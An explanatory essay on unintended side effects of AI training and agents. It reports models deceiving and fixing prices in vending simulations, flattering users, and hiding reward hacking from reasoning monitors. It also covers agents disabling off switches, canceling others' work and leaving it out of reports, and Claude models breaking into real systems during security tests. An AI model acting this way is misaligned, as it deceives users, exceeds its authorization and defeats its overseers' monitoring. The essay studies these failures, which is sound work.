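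Suppose that in 1% of its attempts at a programming task, a model reasons about what the grader will check. These attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds that an attempt includes this reasoning grow by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 per round. After 25 rounds, the odds are about 95 times higher, and nearly half of all attempts include it. If the other attempts come to succeed 60% of the time too, the reasoning stops spreading but does not go away.

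*Physics of RL* extends this reasoning to many tasks at once. The habit of thinking about the grader can help on every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind. If the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do, and gives some advantage on average, then training on more varied tasks favors it. In simulations, even a habit that was very rare at first came to dominate once the tasks were varied enough. The essay lists several unrealistic assumptions behind this, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking attempts.

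Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces toy models with a framework for measuring real training runs. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can find out which one is responsible and change it. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Developers usually vary the training to make a model more generally capable, so if the prediction holds, they could also encourage unwanted reward seeking.

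The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking in practice is mixed. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and that its users or developers liked another. Later versions tended more toward what the grader liked.

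vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's project for a course, and o3 went through a different and probably much longer training run, so both results may be right. Højmark's finding nevertheless rests on a training run that only OpenAI and its partners can examine.

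## Side effects that AI companies found in their own models

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial training run, so the public learns about side effects in commercial models mostly from the companies that trained them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described such cases since 2025. Their accounts are less rigorous than laboratory experiments, but they describe side effects that nobody had set out to produce.

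### The goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy". OpenAI instructed the model in a system prompt to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and used reinforcement learning to reward replies in that style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward also turned out to favor metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. This did not seem alarming at the time, since a single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless.

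With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered in one personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was therefore about 78 times as high as in all the other styles together:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt could explain part of this, because it asked for playful language. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared replies the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other replies to the same task. It compared replies within a task because some tasks, such as writing a fairy tale, call for goblins anyway. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the replies that mentioned these creatures.

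This did not explain the goblins in other styles, since the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion both ways. For example, if goblins went from 3% to 9% of Nerdy replies, they might have gone from 0.04% to 0.12% of the others. The second increase is tiny, but it affects nearly all of ChatGPT's users.

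OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in its training data. Developers often reuse replies from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning. Once the reward has made goblins more common in the replies, some of the examples mention goblins, and a model fine-tuned on these examples mentions them more readily from the start.

Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of replies, each round of reinforcement learning doubles the share, and each new model starts at the previous model's share because it is trained on that model's replies. After four rounds, the share is 1.6%. If each model were trained on fresh examples instead, the share would start at 0.1% each time and never exceed 0.2%. In this simple version, the reward causes all of the increase, and the copying lets it accumulate by keeping the share from falling back between models.

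When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause and mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions. The habit was still in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

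### Business skills and dishonesty

Some of the training for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 focused on business skills and on resisting other AI agents that try to exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, states that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty.

The bad behavior appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that an AI agent in the test runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had used deceptive tactics to make more money, such as forming price cartels and lying about having paid refunds.

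Anthropic says it monitors how different kinds of training affect alignment, but does not otherwise explain how it traced the dishonesty to the business training. That training was probably not the only cause, because Opus 4.6 had already behaved in similar ways and Anthropic says only that the training "contributed".

Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found none of the earlier deception, although the model still occasionally fixed prices. Opus 4.8 was also a much worse shopkeeper than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It tended to leave its machine mostly empty, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated.

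Some of this decline probably has another cause. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost information as a result. When the testers lowered the setting by one level, Opus 4.8 performed much better, but still worse than Opus 4.7. The remaining gap is a fairer estimate of how much the repair reduced performance, though the two models may differ in other ways too.

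Anthropic might have been able to keep some of these skills. A negotiator who bluffs can get better prices, so some of the dishonesty may have helped Opus 4.7 do the job well. But recognizing a fraudulent wholesaler doesn't require lying. Removing the training altogether was like a breeder no longer selecting for growth, when selecting for both growth and health might have kept most of the growth. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

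The improvement in honesty may also have been shallower than it looked. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of getting caught, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about ethics. A model that behaves well to avoid punishment may stop doing so when punishment seems unlikely.

Deception returned in Claude Fable 5, the next model that Andon Labs tested. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a lower offer from a competitor. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. Despite this behavior, Fable 5 made less money than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting.

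Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending test in August, with an average final balance of $11,182, but it also invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

All of this happened in simulations, which the models often recognize as such. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. The tests may therefore exaggerate how dishonest these models would be with real customers.

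### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. The updated model was also sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model sometimes fueled people's anger or urged them to act on impulse.

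OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI did not intend the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update, but it had some warning. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, although none of the tests required before release measured it. Some expert testers said that the update felt slightly off. But the results of the automated tests looked good, and so did those of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The company released the update and later called this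 decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and the update had introduced a reward based on the same buttons. A model trained to get users' approval should do well on such a test whether it gets that approval by being useful or by flattering them.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together tipped the balance. In particular, they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main reward but 3 points higher on user feedback, and that user feedback makes up a share w of the total. The advantage of flattery is then:

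−2(1 − w) + 3w = 5w − 2

Flattery gains points only if w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.15, either change alone brings w to 0.35, and flattery loses 0.25 points. Both changes together bring w to 0.5, and flattery gains 0.5 points. A company that tested each change separately would not find that the two together reward flattery.

This explanation is plausible, but readers have to take it partly on trust. OpenAI published it a week after the release and did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

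The rollback also undid whatever the update had improved. OpenAI promised to test later releases for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. These checks will presumably delay some models that would have been fine.

The company also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A model that praises a mediocre poem does little damage, but the same flattery is dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication. The harm from this tendency therefore depends on what people use the model for, which can change after the developer designs its tests.

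### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that made this reasoning less informative. The trainers penalized the model for taking shortcuts (reward hacking), but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too.

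Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any Gemini product. During training, the model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

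A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Not mentioning it often earns more reward, because the model still gets the reward from the shortcut.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many shortcuts there were of each kind. Assume that the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, and start with 100 of them:

| | Start of training | End of training |
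| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only 10%. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had dropped by more than half, when it had increased. The pig farms whose records left out slaughtered sows had a similar problem.

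Google found the effect by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions in an existing run. It also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of that run as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the first run. Two small runs are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

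Developers can fix this by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the score. This takes little work, but they give up a tempting way to discourage cheating, because the reasoning often reveals a trick that isn't visible in the final answer. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow this rule can still read the reasoning, but they have to base their penalties on what the model does.

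### Chunks of training data

The companies came across these problems one at a time. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such problems systematically. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It typically combines many datasets, which the researchers call chunks, each meant to teach one behavior. Each chunk also contains accidental patterns, such as a type of question that nearly always has the same answer, and the model may learn these along with the behavior.

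Murray and colleagues found that models rejected true facts if the question came in a particular format. Unbalanced training data can cause this type of fault. Suppose a developer teaches a model to correct popular myths by adding 1,000 training questions that begin "Is it true that", and the right answer to 900 of them is no. A model that answers no to every such question gets 90% of them right, but it will also deny things that are true.

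Researchers built one tool to find unexpected behavior in models and another to trace it to the training data responsible. They applied the tools to Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and the open model Tülu 3. The behavior often came from chunks of training data that were unbalanced or did not make clear when the intended behavior should apply. Outsiders can trace the behavior only if the developer has published its training data, as Tülu 3's developers have.

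The goblins fit this account only partly. The Nerdy examples were a chunk of training data with an accidental pattern, and the Nerdy prompt marked exactly when the style applied. If the model had tied the pattern to that prompt, the goblins would have appeared only in the Nerdy personality, but they also appeared outside it. So clearly labeling a chunk of training data may not be enough to contain what the model learns from it.

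### Which side effects companies notice

In all four company cases, the usual measurements looked fine or even improved while the problem grew. Opus 4.7 made good money, GPT-4o's users seemed happy, and Google's model wrote less about cheating. The goblins did not lower any test score. People found the problems by looking at things the training did not score, such as the wording of complaints or what an agent did to earn its profit.

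This approach works best for side effects that are easy to recognize. "Goblin" is a rare, funny word that anyone can count. If the Nerdy reward had made the model slightly too confident, staff would have had no word to search for, and users might have preferred the result. Side effects are also easier to recognize when they appear suddenly. OpenAI recognized the flattery within three days because it arrived all at once, while mentions of goblins increased gradually over several models and took months to explain.

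Companies also choose what to publish. They are probably more willing to describe a problem that they understand and have at least partly fixed, especially if it is amusing, so we can't tell from the known cases how often training has side effects or what share of them are harmful. When OpenAI published its account of the flattery, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it described withdrawing one. But that counts only side effects bad enough to make the company reverse a release. It would leave out the goblins, which lasted through several models.

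## What an AI system disturbs while it pursues a goal

A model could still do damage after a company had trained out all its bad habits, because people rarely specify everything else that matters when they ask for one thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this problem "negative side effects".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. An AI system whose goal covers only some features of the world has no reason to protect the rest, so it may cause any amount of damage to them for even a tiny advantage in its task.

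Amodei and colleagues expected these side effects to be harmful on average, because the world around us is already fairly good by our standards and a random change is more likely to spoil it than improve it. This argument is convincing for an office, which people have arranged to suit themselves, but weaker for things nobody arranged, such as the spread of a disease.

### How an omitted value gets used up

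A robot breaks a vase only if one is in its way, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which an incomplete goal is certain to eventually cause harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, a limited resource forces trade-offs between them, and a robot keeps raising a score that counts only some of those attributes.

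Take a factory with 100 hours of labor a week, which spends a hours on production and b hours on maintenance. Suppose the true value of the result is:

value = √a + √b, with a + b = 100

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. An AI system takes over the schedule when a is 20, and its goal is to increase production, so its proxy counts only a:

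| Production (a) | Maintenance (b) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy works well until the hours are evenly split. After that, each hour moved to production harms the factory more than it helps, and beyond 80 hours it is worse off than at the start. The production figures improve the whole time, and an owner who judged the system by its first few weeks would rightly conclude that it was helping.

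Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute that the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. They also proved that if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, total value eventually drops below any given level. The factory's loss is limited because its value never falls below 10. With logarithms instead of square roots, the value would fall without limit as maintenance approached zero.

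The harm depends on the assumptions. If production and maintenance drew on separate budgets, raising one would not change the other. If the value were a + b, every schedule would be worth 100. If a safety rule reserved 30 hours for maintenance, production would stop at 70 hours and the value would be 13.8, still better than at the start. The theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes its score and that the person never changes the goal.

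Many tasks for AI agents don't meet these conditions. An agent booking a meeting room can stop once it has booked one. The theorem is more relevant to a system that optimizes the same measure for years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a service that recommends articles and videos. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores have to add up to 100 or less. The best service would score 5 on each, for a total of 20. One that pursued only the first two would raise them to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. These invented numbers illustrate the theorem but aren't evidence about real services. Farm animals provide some real evidence, since the traits that breeders left out of their goal were the most likely to deteriorate.

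Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to forbid the robot to change anything that the score omits. If the factory had ten idle hours, the robot could add them to production without taking any from maintenance, but if all 100 hours were in use, it could not increase production at all. The second is to update the goal regularly. A manager who checked the schedule at 50 hours would see that an hour of maintenance had become as valuable as an hour of production, and would stop the robot there. This works only if the robot changes things slowly enough for people to react, which was also Wiener's concern in 1960.

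### Penalizing change

A designer can't tell a robot to leave certain things alone without knowing what they are. Researchers have therefore tried penalizing change in general:

total reward = task reward − λ × change from a baseline

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that could save time by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the shortcut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and the measured change is 0.5 for each. With λ = 10, the penalty for either action is 5 points, so the first robot walks around the vase and the second still breaks the eggs. If λ is below 2, the first robot breaks the vase, and if λ is above 100, the second makes no omelette. If the shortcut were worth more than the omelette,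 no value of λ would give the right result in both cases.

It is also hard to measure change. One obvious measure is whether the robot could still get back to the baseline state. But breaking one vase then brings the maximum penalty, and the robot loses nothing by breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much of the range of possible states the robot has put out of reach:

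change = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) is how easily the robot could get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1.

In a room with ten vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one vase rules out the half of all states in which it is intact, so the change is 0.5. Breaking a second brings it to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. This is an improvement, but the tenth vase adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, though someone would then have to determine which states those are.

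Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured change by its effect on goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

change = sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| ÷ sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Say there are three extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If it pushes a crate into a corner and can't get the crate out again, the scores become 10, 6 and 4, so the change is (0 + 4 + 6) ÷ 30, or about 0.33. If it pushes the crate sideways, the scores become 10, 9 and 10, and the change is about 0.03. The agent therefore prefers to push sideways, although nobody told it to keep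 crates out of corners.

The extra goals can be random, because very different goals often depend on the same things. A broken machine in a factory, for example, makes it harder to produce almost anything there. In one of the tests, five random goals were enough.

### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

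Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a change. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

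Both teams got better results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. The comparison has to include later effects, since a vase doesn't break at the moment the agent puts it on the belt. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty with this baseline would ignore coffee spilled along the way, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using following the road as the baseline, but a designer would have to find a suitable baseline for every task.

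Turner and colleagues penalized an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, because an agent that disables the switch can do more afterward than if people had turned it off. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also prevent the agent from making useful improvements.

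### How well the penalties worked

Both teams tested their methods in tiny grid worlds. They took the test with the crate from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of simple safety problems. Turner and colleagues got these results:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
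| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison is less favorable to attainable utility preservation than it looks. The relative reachability agent used the "never acted" baseline and was penalized only for losses, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass every test with their choices of baseline and penalty. Their own agent planned with a perfect model of its world, and a version without one disabled the off switch.

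Krakovna and colleagues chose λ for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score, which took the side effect into account. A designer who had such a score could make it the goal and would not need a penalty. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing would have ended the game and left it unable to pursue the extra goals.

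*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed other cells that had no effect on its score. In the one task where new cells appeared at random, the penalized agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to speed up learning. In another task, the penalized agent caused only a quarter fewer side effects than the ordinary one. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

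Side effects also tended to increase with the number of different levels in training, though the penalized agent still caused fewer than the ordinary one. This suggests the method may work less well in the real world, which is far more varied than any game.

Recent theoretical work has tried to avoid choosing λ by hand. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact above the task but below deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth. He proves that, under stated assumptions, such an agent stays correctable. But if no reward for the task can outweigh impact, the agent may never do the task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise λ after each harmful outcome and lower it after harmless ones, which works only if someone notices the harm.

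### Side effects of language-model agents

Tests published in 2026 indicate that the problem Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 persists. It might have gone away by itself, because a language model has read a great deal about everyday objects such as vases and can often guess what a request leaves unsaid.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorized and counted any others as side effects. For example, if a user asks a model to answer a customer's email about an outage and the model also comments on an internal ticket, the comment is a side effect. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal.

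The second figure is misleadingly high. It includes 45 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The model was supposed to ask which one the user meant, so any change it made counted as a violation. But the scoring treated the goal as achieved whatever the model did. Without these requests, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects.

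The researchers also found about twice as many side effects when an item was linked to others, as in a series of meetings. Their figures imply that the increase came entirely from the ambiguous requests, since the rate for clear requests was about 7 to 9% with or without links. The links seem to have made models worse at recognizing when they should ask for clarification.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, although Qwen achieved the goal only slightly more often. Instructing three of the models to confirm actions before taking them reduced side effects by 52 to 71%, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising λ involves the same kind of trade-off.

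*ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) tests harder cases, in which the agent needs something that another task is already using. One agent, which had to start a training job, shut down a running service to free the graphics processor. Another needed a room for eight people, so it canceled a team's regular meeting and reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs completed the requested task and broke the other one. Every case contained a conflict by design, so this rate does not measure how often agents do such things in normal use.

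The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5% of those. Ignorance therefore explains little of the damage, and Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" describes it better. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work, the rate fell only to 38.2%. If the damage came only from what the request left out, adding that sentence should have helped much more. Training that rewards finished tasks may have taught the models to give other people's work too little weight.

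In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that the researchers checked, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it, so the user did not find out. The researchers call this "deceptive concealment", but leaving something out of a short summary does not prove an intention to deceive.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, some models did this kind of damage outside a simulation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during security tests. OpenAI had reported a similar event nine days earlier. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

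In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a practice target. The instructions said that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. Because of a configuration mistake, the model did have internet access. The models searched the internet for the secret and broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. The September analysis found biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even though this could do harm. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents and no goal beyond the assigned task. These findings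 do not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that incident had deliberately given the model internet access.

Incomplete instructions and dispositions from training both seem to have contributed to the incidents, to different degrees in different models. Anthropic reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a clearer instruction might have prevented that incident. Claude Mythos 5's behavior changed little when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so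 a clearer instruction would probably have helped less.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and employees for a separate investigation.

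An impact penalty might not have stopped Mythos 5. The penalty depends on the agent's estimate of what its actions will change, and a model that treats real systems as simulated will estimate that it is harming nobody. A separate monitor can make the same mistake if it relies on the model's account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted that reasoning. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behavior. The company also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That precaution works whether or not a model treats its surroundings as real.

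## How well side effects can be predicted

Penalties, monitors and tests work better when somebody has foreseen what might go wrong. Predicting that a technology will have some side effect is usually easy, since nearly every drug has side effects. Predicting what the side effect will be and how large is harder, and people have sometimes named one correctly but badly misjudged its size.

### Leaded gasoline and CFCs

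The American engineer Thomas Midgley developed leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), both of which did enormous harm. Experts warned about leaded gasoline from the start, but nobody foresaw the damage from CFCs.

In 1921 Midgley, then at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from car exhausts might endanger the public. Midgley took a long break in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 the additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

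The following April, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline, in cars that needed it, before the public noticed. The Surgeon General called a conference in May, and a government committee then studied 252 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. The committee also warned that wider use might produce different results, and asked for more studies. For the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. The United States finished phasing out leaded gasoline for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

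Henderson identified the harm and was roughly right about how it would develop. He could not have known how large it would be, because researchers found only decades later that amounts of lead too small to cause obvious symptoms can lower children's intelligence.

CFCs were introduced to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found that CFCs could replace these gases, and in 1930 he showed an audience that CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle.

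Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they eventually drift up into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light there splits off their chlorine, which then destroys ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

CFCs are chemically stable, which made them safe in a kitchen but also let them reach the ozone layer. Each chlorine atom they release there comes out of the reactions that destroy ozone unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

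Nobody in 1930 could have measured the small traces of CFCs that the scientist James Lovelock found in the air in the early 1970s. Lovelock concluded that they posed no conceivable hazard. Merton would have classed the ozone damage as a result of ignorance. Leaded gasoline better fits his category of "imperious immediacy of interest", because its makers had been warned and wanted the product anyway.

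Scientists knew how CFCs destroy ozone but still failed to predict how bad the damage would be. In 1984 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to reduce the world's ozone by 2 to 4% in the long run. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The committee was forecasting a global average, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the models of the time had not predicted a hole over Antarctica because they left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds in the polar winter.

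Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, whereas the United States took about 70 years to remove lead from gasoline. So governments can be slow to act even when they are warned early. Part of the reason may be that courts and legislatures are reactive, as Andrews describes them. A lawsuit normally requires evidence of harm, and a legislature rarely acts until a problem has attracted publicity. Lawsuits and legislation therefore don't work well against a poison whose effects appear slowly and are hard to trace to their source.

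### How often warnings are wrong

Lead and CFCs are famous cases because the warnings about them turned out to be right. To decide how seriously to take a new warning, we also need to know how often warnings are wrong.

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume review by the European Environment Agency (2001 and 2013), mostly describes hazards that governments were slow to act on. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had cited as false alarms, in which governments had supposedly regulated something harmless. They judged that only four were false alarms, including one over saccharin, an artificial sweetener that regulators had suspected of causing cancer. In most of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question.

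Hansen and Tickner counted only cases in which a government had acted, so their review doesn't show that 95% of warnings are correct. Suppose scientists issued 1,000 warnings, 300 were mistaken, and regulators ignored all but four of the mistaken ones. Hansen and Tickner would then have counted only four false alarms, even though 30% of the warnings were wrong. The review does show that critics of regulation had compiled a poor list of examples. But the agency favors precaution, and someone with different views might have classified more of the disputed cases as false alarms.

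### Forecasts about the telephone

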